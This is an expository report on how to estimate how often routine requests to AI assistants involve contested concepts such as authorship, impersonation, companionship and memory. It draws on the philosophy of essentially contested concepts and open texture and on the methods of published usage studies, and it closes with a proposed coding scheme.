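# How often routine requests to AI assistants involve contested concepts, and how to estimate it

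## When a request involves a contested concept

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write letters, speak in someone else's voice, have company and keep track of things. These uses involve the everyday concepts of authorship, impersonation, companionship and memory, which people developed for dealing with one another when no machine could take part. A concept is contested when competent speakers who know the facts still apply it differently to the same case. How often ordinary requests involve contested concepts affects how much conceptual judgement an assistant needs in daily use.

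Suppose an employee has missed a deadline and asks an assistant for a short apology to her boss. The assistant returns four sentences, and she changes a word and sends them under her own name. People who agree on every fact about how the email came about may still disagree about whether she is its author or merely its sender. She decided to apologise, she answers for the message, and she may well feel the regret it expresses. But she did not find the words, and some people hold that finding the words is part of apologising, because the effort shows the other person that the apology is sincere.

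Most users who ask an assistant to write a work email presumably never ask who its author is. If the email tells a boss when a report will arrive, nobody will mark it, pay for it or claim copyright in it, so the answer makes no practical difference and the word "author" never comes up. If the same user submitted four pages of the assistant's prose for a university course, she would soon face the question. A request can involve a contested concept without anyone noticing, which makes such requests hard to count.

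### Disputes that outlast the facts

The phrase "essentially contested concepts" comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with two remarks about a picture, that it is an oil painting and that it is a work of art. If one person calls it an oil painting and another calls it tempera, they can settle the matter by looking at the paint, because they agree on what "oil painting" means. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, there may be nothing left to look at, because they disagree about the proper use of the phrase.

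Gallie then imagined a championship without points or judges. The teams play a game something like skittles, each in its own style, with one bowling for speed and another for straightness. Each group of supporters sincerely calls its own team "the champions" because it thinks that team plays the game best. Gallie held that a concept of this kind credits someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, people can rank those parts differently, and unforeseen circumstances may change what counts as achieving it. His fifth condition, which he treated as the defining one, is that each party knows others contest its use of the word and has at least some grasp of their criteria.

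Gallie also answered the objection that the teams are playing different games and using "champions" for different concepts. He argued that the teams share an exemplar, a past team or tradition whose play they all accept as the way to play the game, and that each style grew out of imitating it. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether a chatbot can be a friend are disagreeing about the same concept as long as they start from the same clear cases of friendship and weigh the features of those cases differently.

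Only part of Gallie's account applies here. Calling someone an author or a friend gives them credit, but calling someone an impersonator is closer to an accusation, and "memory" is mostly not a term of praise. The employee with her email is not using "author" against anyone, so her case doesn't meet the fifth condition. Requiring all five conditions would exclude much of what is at issue with assistants, whereas the looser definition above includes it.

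Friedrich Waismann described how it can be unclear whether a word applies even when no one disagrees about values. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his examples from 1945. If the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, would it be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species? Nothing speakers have said or done so far settles the answer. Waismann called this feature of words open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is already vague, and people can make it precise by setting a number of grains. "Gold" isn't vague in practice, but a substance might turn up that passes every chemical test for gold and emits a new sort of radiation. No definition can rule out every case of this kind in advance.

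Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, quotes Waismann as limiting this claim to most empirical concepts and exempting those of logic and mathematics. Ogleznev also discusses the version that made the idea famous among lawyers, H. L. A. Hart's rule "No vehicles in the park". A truck is plainly a vehicle, but a motorised wheelchair is a doubtful case. The wheelchair is a milder case than Waismann's cat because the doubt concerns a familiar object at the edge of the word's meaning.

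The closest model for what assistants do to words is the example of open texture in Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, the word "mother", which Shapiro and Roberts also quote. The woman who produced the egg used to be the one who carried the child and, adoption aside, the one who reared it. Technology can now divide these roles among three women, and Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which is the real mother. On Shapiro and Roberts's reading, ordinary use of the word presupposed that the roles went together, and the open texture shows when that presupposition fails. Speakers can then simply decide the new cases, let the word take on two senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother".

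Almost any word for things in the world has open texture, meaning that its usual criteria could fail to settle a case. Concept breakdown occurs when a new technology causes that failure by separating features that used to occur together, as happened with "mother."

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not satisfactorily separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. This matters for counting breakdowns, because the two are also easy to confuse in requests to assistants. A user who wonders whether the product has kept last week's conversation is asking a factual question, and the settings page may answer it. A breakdown is a case where the question remains even after the facts are known.

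### What a technology can do to a concept

Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, distinguish three kinds of disruption. In a conceptual gap, speakers have no concept that classifies the new thing. In a conceptual overlap, more than one concept, or more than one reading of a concept, fits it, and the candidates compete. In a misalignment, which is harder to notice, people apply an existing concept without difficulty, but applying it works against their own aims. Hopster and Löhr do not claim that the list is complete.

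Their historical example is the mechanical ventilator. By the 1960s, it could keep some patients breathing indefinitely even though severe brain injuries had left them with no significant brain activity. Doctors and families did not know whether to call these patients alive or dead. The answer affected whether surgeons might take their organs for transplant, and whether switching off the machine would be killing or letting die. A new concept, brain death, eventually resolved the matter, together with rules for treating patients in that state. Hopster and Löhr classify the episode as a gap. They add that the new concept improved only on the confusion the ventilator had caused, since nobody needed the concept before the machine existed.

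The episode doesn't fit neatly under the label of a conceptual gap, because the first problem was a contradiction in the concept of death rather than a missing word. Before ventilators, a person who no longer breathed unaided was dead, and a person whose heart was beating was not. Ventilators produced patients who met both criteria. Experts lacked a name for a body with a beating heart and no brain activity only after they had moved the criterion for death to the brain. Hopster and colleagues (2023) accept in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* that one person may see a gap where another sees an overlap.

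Hopster and Löhr's example of overlap is love between people and robots. People who judge love by behaviour will say that a robot loves if it talks and acts like a lover, while those who think love depends on inner states, such as motives and intentions, will say that present robots do not love. Their example of misalignment is a public dispute from 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter that referred to "digital minds" and asked for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Critics at the DAIR Institute, an AI ethics research group, replied that such language attributes agency to software and so draws accountability away from the companies that build it. Of the four concepts, memory seems the most likely to involve misalignment. People readily say that an assistant "remembers" them, and the word may create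 expectations about forgetting that the product does not meet.

Critics argued in 2024 that when a technology disrupts a concept, the disruption is something more than doubt about whether the word applies. Löhr had equated the two in earlier work, at least as a stipulation. Astronomers had no doubt that the word "planet" excluded planet-like bodies around other stars, because a planet orbited the sun, yet they needed a new word, "exoplanet", for those bodies. Conversely, physicists in 2011 were very unsure whether to believe measurements of neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, but the problem was a badly attached fibre-optic cable, not their concepts.

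The critics define a disruption as an interruption in the normal working of a concept, a cluster of concepts or a whole conceptual scheme, and they consider it more severe the more urgently people need a change. In a mild case, a word is missing and everybody knows it. A more serious case leaves people unsure what to say, but they can manage for a while with related words, as they could approximate "privacy" by talking about dignity, liberty and confidentiality. The ventilator case was severe because "alive" and "dead" exclude each other, so people could not combine them even temporarily.

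If the critics are right, counting puzzled users is a poor way to measure how often concepts break down. It would miss people who use a word fluently even though its criteria no longer agree, and it would include people who are only puzzled about practical matters, such as how to delete a chat.

### Old disputes and new ones

People argued about ghostwriting long before machines could draft letters, for example over whether a politician is the author of a memoir that a hired writer composed. Asking an assistant to write something for a person to sign raises the same argument, and it would be wrong to attribute it to AI. Hopster and colleagues note that technology often involves concepts that were already vague or contested, so there was no settled use to disrupt. They mention the concept of a human, which people have disputed throughout intellectual history and which robots give them a new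 reason to dispute.

A simple way to tell an inherited dispute from a breakdown that AI causes is to imagine a human helper in the assistant's place and see whether the disagreement stays the same. If a colleague had drafted the apology to the boss, people who think an apology needs one's own words would object just as much, and people who think a signature is enough would be just as content, so the assistant has inherited this dispute. But suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her day every evening and calls it her friend. If the chatbot were a human pen friend, most of the disagreement would disappear. People disagree because she now gets patient, attentive replies, perhaps with nobody behind them who cares how her day went. This dispute is a breakdown caused by AI, because in people the attention and the caring usually came together, and where they did not, somebody was pretending.

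Swapping the assistant for a ghostwriter is a rough test. Ghostwriters cost money, so few people had one for an email to the boss, and one might argue that a practice changes its nature once everybody can afford it. The swap also hides the fact that a second person wrote the politician's memoir and could claim authorship, whereas the assistant's draft may have no other author. This is a new problem for anyone who believes that every text has a human author. It seems a weak reason to say the concept of authorship breaks down for a four-sentence apology, though it may be a better one for a novel.

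Whether a concept is contested also depends on who is asked. Hopster and colleagues point out that disruption depends on the concepts a community starts with. For example, robots that blur the line between animate and inanimate would do little to disturb people who already ascribe agency to artefacts. Panels of judges from different countries could therefore disagree about whether the same case is a breakdown or an ordinary case.

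### Which concept a request falls under

Counting needs borders, or the same request will land in different piles depending on who sorts it. These are the rules for the four concepts:

- Text in the user's own name is authorship.
- The words, voice or likeness of another real person is impersonation.
- A relationship with the assistant itself is companionship.
- Storing, recalling or deleting is memory.

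A request for a love letter that the user will sign involves authorship, whatever the letter is about. A question about how to save a marriage falls under none of the four concepts, since the relationship is not with the assistant. Playing an invented pirate is not impersonation, because the pirate is not a real person, but if the user comes to treat the pirate as a boyfriend, the request belongs under companionship. Help with learning French vocabulary does not count under memory, because it concerns the user's memory and not the assistant's.

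An aide who asks for a letter that the minister will sign is asking for another real person's words, so the request counts as impersonation under the rule, even if the minister ordered the letter and nobody is misled. Many people will find this odd, but it is tolerable as long as the label marks a topic and not an offence. A request can also meet two rules. A man who wants an evening talk with his late father, in the father's turns of phrase, is asking for a real person's voice and perhaps also for the assistant's company. His request is counted under both concepts but only once in the total.

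### Three shares

"Requests that involve a contested concept" can refer to three very different quantities. None has an established name, so the names below are this report's own.

The **contact share** is the share of requests whose subject or product falls under one of the four concepts, disputed or not. The **breakdown share** is the part of the contact share in which an AI's involvement leads informed people to disagree on whether the concept applies. The **consequence share** is the part of the breakdown share in which settling the dispute differently would change what the assistant should do.

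Each share includes the next, so none can be larger than the one before it. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 requests fall under one of the four concepts, informed people disagree about 30 of those because of the AI, and the answer makes a practical difference in 3 of those 30. The shares are then 30%, 3% and 0.3% of all requests. Using the contact share to estimate how often an assistant must settle a conceptual dispute would, in this example, overstate the frequency a hundredfold.

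Defining the breakdown share by disagreement is practical because people who read conversations can record whether they disagree. But the share will then tend to count conflicts and miss milder gaps in vocabulary. In a case like the exoplanets, everyone agrees that the old word does not fit, so the case is not counted even though the old vocabulary has failed.

Hopster and Löhr's account of what concepts are for gives the reason for separating out the consequence share. Calling someone a friend already suggests how to treat that person. When a rule of conduct depends on a word, as the rules on organ removal depended on "dead", a dispute about the word is a dispute about what to do, but often no such rule applies.

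The apology email counts toward the contact share because it involves authorship, but under the human-helper test it does not count toward the breakdown or consequence share. The evening conversation with the chatbot counts toward the contact share because it involves companionship. It also counts toward the breakdown share, because informed people disagree about whether the relationship is a friendship, and they disagree because one party is a machine. On most evenings it does not count toward the consequence share. If the user writes that her sister rang today, a good reply takes an interest and does not invent a sister for the assistant, whether or not the user and the assistant are friends. But if she asks whether to cancel dinner with a neighbour to stay and talk, the answer might well depend on what kind of relationship this is, so messages from the same user can count toward different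 shares.

One request that counts toward the consequence share is "Forget what I told you about my brother's illness." Suppose the product keeps a short note about him, separate from the old conversation, and the assistant can delete the note but not the conversation. A person who has truly forgotten something can no longer bring it up and no longer holds it anywhere. Deleting the note meets only the first condition, since the assistant will not mention the illness again but the text is still on a server. Someone who considers this forgetting will want the assistant to delete the note and report that the job is done. Others will consider that report false and want the assistant to explain what remains and how to remove it.

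One could reply that a careful assistant would mention the leftover conversation on either view. The request would then return to the breakdown share, because the assistant could state the facts without relying on the word "forget". The size of the consequence share depends partly on how often an assistant can do this.

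## How usage studies classify conversations without people reading them

Measuring any of the three shares means deciding which requests in a large sample of real ones involve authorship, impersonation, companionship or memory. The companies that run the assistants hold most of these requests. Users put private matters into them, and people couldn't read millions of messages a day, so the companies use language models to read them. Their researchers work from labels, counts and short summaries.

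Anthropic's tool Clio groups similar conversations and derives topics from those groups. OpenAI's largest study of ChatGPT sorted messages into categories its researchers had set beforehand. Neither company was looking for contested concepts, so it matters what each method would pick up by accident.

### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and extracts facets from each one. Simple code can work out some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku) receives the transcript and a question, usually "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Its answer must be at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. The employee's apology email might be summarized as "The user asked for a short apology to a manager about a missed deadline."

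A second model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups. It places k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses k, which can run into the thousands. Anthropic keeps its choices of k secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

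Next, a larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It gets 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, which helps it describe what sets the cluster apart. The same model then builds the hierarchy by proposing broader headings for neighbouring clusters, merging duplicate headings, assigning each cluster to the heading that fits best, and renaming the headings to match their contents. The number of groups shrinks by the same factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 headings at the top has about 100 headings in the middle.

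Clio protects privacy at four points in this process:

- The model that summarises a conversation leaves out private information.
- Clio discards clusters that have too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
- The model that describes a cluster also leaves out private information.
- Another model checks the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains some.

To test these layers, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate text for privacy from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more privacy. A 3 means the details narrow the person down to a few thousand people. In an audit of 5,000 conversations (a table of the runs lists 25,000), about 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after the summary step. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The auditing model had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples.

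### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio by having Claude generate 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics, and checking whether Clio assigned them to the right topics. Clio was 94% accurate, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, partly, they think, because Claude's evasiveness had made the synthetic conversations worse.

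This test is easier than counting real requests. A model wrote each conversation to fit one topic, whereas real users change the subject. The researchers also supplied the 20 correct headings, which Clio normally has to generate itself. And putting a conversation under "financial planning" is easier than deciding whether a user is treating the assistant as a friend.

Anthropic also had raters compare 200 real conversations with their summaries by hand. They found 96% of the summaries accurate, or 93% for the half that came from ordinary traffic. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. If a user spends an hour on a spreadsheet and then asks the assistant to forget what she said about her brother, the summary may well cover only the spreadsheet.

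The hand check required someone to read 200 original conversations to learn whether the summaries were right, although Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that employees get no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research. Anthropic also runs a separate version of Clio for safety work. It omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts.

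Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming each is about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Extracting facets accounts for $45.00 of this, labelling the clusters for $3.75, and building the hierarchy for $0.06.

### Why clusters hide rare disputes

Clio deletes clusters below a minimum size because a description of five people's conversations might identify one of them. This also removes unusual requests. For example, if only a handful of users in a sample ask an assistant to speak as a dead parent, and their requests form a separate cluster, the results will not include it. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

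Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested the effects of such a threshold. He generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses, in many of them. A simple pipeline clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one. When Mehta published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and masked anything in the descriptions that looked like an identifier, the descriptions no longer leaked any planted strings.

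The quoting made the leaks almost inevitable, as Mehta says. Clio's descriptions paraphrase, so we can learn little about Clio from the 50 leaks. The defence also had an advantage because its masking rules included patterns for the planted strings. Since Mehta applied the threshold and the masking together, his results cannot show how much the threshold contributed.

The more relevant result here is that the defence cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. The remaining clusters still held 1,699 of the 1,835 planted strings, or 93%. Because Mehta planted the strings at random, the deleted clusters probably held only about 7% of the conversations. A threshold like this barely affects the picture of common uses, but it removes much of the variety and is likely to remove rare kinds of dispute.

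Even without a threshold, clustering by topic would scatter many disputes across different clusters. The request to forget a brother's illness would probably be grouped with conversations about family health, and a request to forget a failed job interview with conversations about careers. Each cluster would be large enough to publish, but neither title would mention memory. If 1% of the conversations in a cluster include a request to forget something, a random draw of 50 summaries has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of containing none of them. Even if one is drawn, the model will leave it out of the title because it is instructed to describe most of the group.

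### Putting one question to every conversation

Clio can also have a model answer a set question about each conversation and count the answers, without any clustering. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each conversation related, even loosely, to American politics or voting. In another run, a model rated how concerning 500,000 conversations were, from 1 to 5. On the 200 conversations that people had checked, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

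A researcher interested in memory could ask, "Does the user ask the assistant to store, recall or delete something?" The requests about the brother and the job interview would both count, whatever clusters they belonged to. If 0.3% of a million conversations got a "Yes", the count would be 3,000, which is large enough to publish and contains no one's words. At the prices Tamkin and colleagues used, asking the question would cost roughly $33 per 100,000 conversations, since almost all the expense is in feeding in the transcripts.

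A researcher could estimate the contact share by asking the classifier four questions of this kind and correcting for its errors. The breakdown share is harder to estimate because a model would have to predict whether informed people would disagree about a case, and the researcher would need to check its predictions against how people actually judged such cases.

To study rare behaviour, researchers can screen conversations with a quick question, then apply more careful ones to those that pass. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, started with 1,499,397 interactions from one week in December 2025. Screening kept 110,233 of them, or 7.35%, which were then analysed with purpose-built classifiers. This method makes large samples practical, but the later steps miss any case that the screen wrongly rejects.

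*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study to use purpose-built facets. Stanford researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them through Clio on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The 17 facets include how much is at stake in a task, who leads the work, whether the user is learning and where the collaboration runs into trouble. Stanford received data on 891 clusters and never saw the conversations.

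For these facets, the model answers set questions about much more than a conversation's topic. To rate the stakes of a task, it considers whether the user could undo a mistake, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. It must cite evidence from the transcript before choosing one of four levels. The model placed 56% of conversations with a task to assess in the top two levels, "consequential" and "high stakes".

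Two other facets are related to authorship. In 72% of conversations the human led and the AI assisted. Users took the output without changing it in 21% of the conversations with the lowest stakes and 13% of those with the highest, though Shao and colleagues note that some will have edited the text after leaving the chat. People could accept these facts and still disagree about authorship, as they do about whether the employee who led the work on her apology email wrote it.

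The team tested each facet on only ten conversations from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations, by comparing its own labels with the model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the questions until all the labels matched on those same conversations. That result shows only that the wording fits the conversations the team used to write it. Even if the model labelled ten new conversations correctly, its error rate could still be about a quarter.

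A further test on 10,000 WildChat conversations checked that the answers did not all fall into one category. It used normalised entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. The facet for stakes scored 0.75. A useful facet needs some spread, but labels assigned at random would score close to 1.

Before sharing the data, Anthropic also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total. This hardly matters for most of the Stanford team's questions, but it might matter a great deal for impersonation, because the removed conversations could include people who wanted to pose as somebody else, and all impersonation conversations together may be less than 5% of the total.

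### The ChatGPT study and its 24 categories

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) chose their categories in advance. They sampled one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. An internal OpenAI tool, Privacy Filter, removed personal details. The model GPT-5 mini then labelled each message, and the researchers saw only the labels.

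The model also received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because many messages are unclear on their own. For example, after a request for cultural activities to do with teenagers, "10 more" clearly means ten more activities. The researchers cut messages longer than 5,000 characters down to that length, since very long inputs can make the labels less reliable.

The classifier has 24 categories, which Chatterji and colleagues combine into seven topics:

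| Topic | Categories |
|---|---|
| Writing | Fiction; translation; personal writing or communication; arguments and summaries; editing or critiquing the user's own text |
| Practical Guidance | Teaching and tutoring; how-to advice; ideas for creative projects; self-care, health, fitness or beauty |
| Technical Help | Programming; calculations; analysing data |
| Multimedia | Interpreting an image; making an image; making or finding other media |
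| Seeking Information | Recipes and cooking; products to buy; specific facts |
| Self-Expression | Games and role play; relationships and personal reflection; chitchat and greetings |
| Other/Unknown | Unclear; other; asking about the model |

Authorship fits this list best. The instructions to the model give "Compose an apology email to my boss" as an example of personal writing or communication. Most requests for text that someone will sign should fall under Writing, although that topic also includes translations and summaries that nobody will present as their own.

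Companionship is spread over all three categories of Self-Expression. "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" is an example of games and role play, and "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" is an example of chitchat. A worried message about a marriage counts as relationships and personal reflection, even if the user wants only advice, not company.

The classification has no category for impersonation or memory, so nobody can work out the contact share for either concept from the published figures. A letter for a minister to sign would probably count as personal writing, a talk with a late father as role play, and a rap in the style of Drake as fiction. The model would have to put "Forget what I told you about my brother's illness" in a category such as "other" or "asking about the model", along with many messages that have nothing to do with memory.

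The model also gives each message exactly one label. If a user asks for several things, it picks the category most relevant to the last message. Using a single label makes the percentages add up to 100, but it hides overlap between categories. When the woman who tells a chatbot about her day asks it to help her write to her sister, the model labels the message Writing, even if she asked the chatbot because it is her friend and would have asked nobody else.

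Chatterji and colleagues leave out several groups of users and conversations:

- users who gave their age as under 18
- users who opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
- users who were not logged in
- conversations that users had deleted
- accounts that OpenAI had banned or that were no longer active
- Business, Enterprise and Education plans

Some of these exclusions probably affect the four concepts unequally. People may be more likely to delete an intimate conversation than a recipe, and those who opt out of training may discuss more private matters. Both would lower the figures for companionship. Leaving out the Education plan removes some of the students for whom authorship of an essay matters most. We can't tell from the study how large these effects are, because the missing messages were never classified.

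The sampling method may also affect the results. If every conversation supplies one message, a message in a 100-message conversation is a hundredth as likely to be selected as a question asked on its own. The researchers describe weighting the sample to match the total number of messages on each day, but this would not by itself correct the imbalance. If people who use the assistant for company tend to have long conversations, their messages could be underrepresented. Tamkin and colleagues counted all conversations equally in some Clio runs and gave long conversations more weight in others, so percentages from two studies may differ even when users behave the same way.

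Privacy thresholds hide small groups in this study too. To link messages to occupations, Chatterji and colleagues used a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. Just one type of work activity met that threshold in the work messages of people in legal jobs, so the study doesn't show what they ask for second most often.

### What a kappa of 0.56 means

The researchers tested their classifier on WildChat so that nobody would have to read ChatGPT users' messages. Three annotators labelled 149 messages, and the majority label counted as correct. The annotators saw the user's message and a one-sentence summary of what came before it.

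The study reports the results as kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Suppose two people look through 100 messages for requests about memory, and each flags ten. If they flagged at random, they would both say "no" to about 81 messages and both say "yes" to about one, so they would agree on 82% without having read anything. Cohen's kappa is the agreement they achieve beyond this level, as a fraction of the most they could achieve:

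kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people actually agree on 91 messages, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For a rare category, a 91% agreement rate can therefore be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

For the seven topics, Chatterji and colleagues report a kappa of 0.56 between the model and the majority choice of the annotators, and an average kappa of 0.47 between pairs of annotators. If chance agreement were 20%, a figure assumed here for illustration, the model would have matched the majority on about 65% of messages, and two annotators would have matched each other on about 58%.

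The model agrees with the annotators about as well as one more person would. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.46 for the annotators alone and 0.48 with the model added. This is a fairer comparison than measuring the model against the majority choice of three annotators, which is steadier than any one annotator's choice and so easier to agree with. Agreement with the majority therefore doesn't show that the model is better than people at this task.

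Agreement depended heavily on the question. The model's kappa with the majority of annotators was 0.83 on whether a message was related to work, but 0.14 on whether the user seemed satisfied with the answer. The annotators averaged only 0.20 among themselves on satisfaction. The study still included the satisfaction classifier, partly because its labels were somewhat related to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Classifying companionship is probably more like classifying satisfaction than classifying work, since the classifier has to infer from a few lines of text how someone feels about the assistant.

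The model assigned Self-Expression less often than the annotators did, which suggests that the true share of such messages is higher than the published one. The evidence is slight, because relationship talk and role play together made up only 2.4% of ChatGPT messages, and at that rate 149 messages would include about four. The published kappa also covers only the seven broad topics. The study gives no separate figure for how reliably the model recognises any of the 24 categories, which are the source of the most quoted numbers on companionship.

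Settling each label by majority makes contested concepts harder to study, because it treats disagreement between annotators as an error to remove, and the breakdown share consists of disagreement. Annotators may also disagree because a message is unclear or because two categories overlap, so a low kappa does not show that a concept is contested. A study of contested concepts would therefore need to keep every annotator's answer and ask for the reason behind it.

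### Newer figures from the companies

OpenAI now publishes this kind of analysis regularly as OpenAI Signals. The first release, in February 2026, drew on 100,000 conversations from free and paid consumer accounts between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). In its *2026Q1 update*, OpenAI invites researchers to download the data, and by October 2026 its website had figures for September. These figures cover individual ChatGPT plans but not enterprise customers or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use.

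Regularly published usage data can show how quickly a new feature changes what people ask for. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that Multimedia rose to 7.8% of messages after the company launched a new image generator in April 2026. A new memory feature could increase requests about memory just as quickly, so an estimate from 2025 may already be out of date. But published data can show such a rise only if they include a category for those requests.

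Microsoft's researchers took a similar approach in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Bing Copilot. Automatic filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses before the researchers received the data. The researchers ran their classifiers on secure servers, analysed files that contained only the classifiers' output, and reported only figures that combined data from more than 200 users.

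### Conversations that outsiders can read

All these studies depend on a company's willingness to ask the question, but anyone can read public conversation logs, write new categories for them and have several people judge the same request. WildChat contains about a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a public website and agreed to share what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of similar size, comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. Chatterji and colleagues also published their labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, so outsiders can check how their classifier labeled a request to impersonate somebody.

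But the people in these logs are not typical users. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both, they found that in many WildChat conversations, users asked for prompts to paste into Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS had more users testing what a model could do or would refuse, and their requests included a large cluster for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Programming was common everywhere, at 15–25% of conversations. Shao and colleagues gave WildChat's skewed user base as a reason for working with Anthropic's data instead.

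Of the four concepts, companionship and memory are probably the most affected by the skew. Someone who wants a companion has little reason to look for one on a public research page that shares conversations with strangers. Public logs therefore seem better suited to estimating what share of authorship requests people disagree about than to estimating how common companionship is. Even the authorship estimate assumes that a WildChat user's request for a cover letter resembles a ChatGPT user's, which is plausible but untested.

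Researchers can also ask people to donate their histories. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Unlike a sample of single messages, a complete history can show that a user returned to the chatbot every evening for months. But people willing to share their complete histories may also be unusual, perhaps because they have told the chatbot less.

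Zaman and Garimella also showed why companies hesitate to release the text of conversations. They removed every message in which a user openly stated something like age, gender or religion, and asked a model to guess the user's details from the rest. The guesses scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false ones. The model made systematic mistakes, taking half of the women for men and correctly identifying no users aged 45 or over. Removing names and personal statements from a log would therefore still expose many users' details and leave other users open to false conclusions about who they are.

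## From a topic count to an estimate of contested requests

None of the usage studies described so far reports a breakdown share. They count topics, and a topic label can't show whether sensible people would disagree about, for example, whether a chatbot is somebody's friend. To estimate the breakdown share, researchers would have to show real requests to people, find out where they disagree and why, and then estimate how common such requests are in all traffic. A classifier can help with the counting if researchers know how often it is wrong.

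### What to ask the coders

A codebook is the set of written instructions that coders follow when they label text. Here it would open with the border rules for the four concepts and then ask five questions about each request:

1. Does it fall under authorship, impersonation, companionship or memory?
2. Does the concept apply? For example, is this user the author of this email? Coders may answer "yes", "no" or "I can't tell from what I have read".
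3. Why?
4. Would your answer change if a human helper had done the assistant's part?
5. If the opposite answer to question 2 were right, should the assistant have done anything differently?

Question 1 gives the contact share. A request belongs to the breakdown share if the coders disagree on question 2 but their answers to question 4 suggest they would mostly agree about a human helper. Question 5 then identifies the consequence share.

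The coders should differ in country, age, occupation and how much they use assistants. Five computer science graduates might all say that a chatbot cannot be a friend, but that would mainly show what computer science graduates think.

Even a varied panel will miss some disputes. Suppose one person in ten holds the minority view about a request. Five coders chosen at random will all hold the majority view 59% of the time (0.9^5), and the request will look uncontested. Coders also make mistakes. If each mislabels 3% of perfectly clear requests, at least one of the five will mislabel 14% of them, and these false disputes could easily outnumber the real ones. Counting a request as contested only when at least two coders dissent reduces the false disputes to about 0.8% of clear requests, but it then detects the one-in-ten view only 8% of the time. No voting rule is good at both detecting minority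 views and excluding mistakes, so researchers have to review the split votes to find out why the coders disagreed.

### Telling a dispute from a mistake

Some disagreements between coders end when they read more of the conversation. One coder might mark the message "Make it sound more like him" as impersonation while another does not. If the earlier turns show that "he" is a pirate in the user's novel, both will agree that no real person is involved. Other disagreements end when the coders share a definition. A coder who thinks impersonation means fraud may leave out a letter the minister ordered until someone points to the border rule.

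The case of the woman who talks to a chatbot every evening is different. One coder writes that a friend is someone who would worry if she stopped calling. Another writes that the chatbot listens better than most people's friends do. Both have read the whole conversation and understood the question, and each can explain the other's view, so their disagreement is good evidence that the concept is contested. But people can also invent a reason to defend a slip, so it would help to give the coders the same request again a few weeks later. They should usually give the same answer if it reflected a real opinion, and probably won't if it was a slip.

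A shared definition can remove a dispute from the results if it adopts one side's view. If the codebook defines a friend as "a being that cares about you", most coders will agree that the chatbot is not one, and the breakdown share for companionship will drop towards zero because of the definition. The definitions should settle which request is under discussion and how the product works, but leave the disputed criterion open. Researchers could also have coders judge the same requests under two rival definitions. If coders agree under each definition but their verdict changes with the definition, the original split was probably about the concept and not about careless reading.

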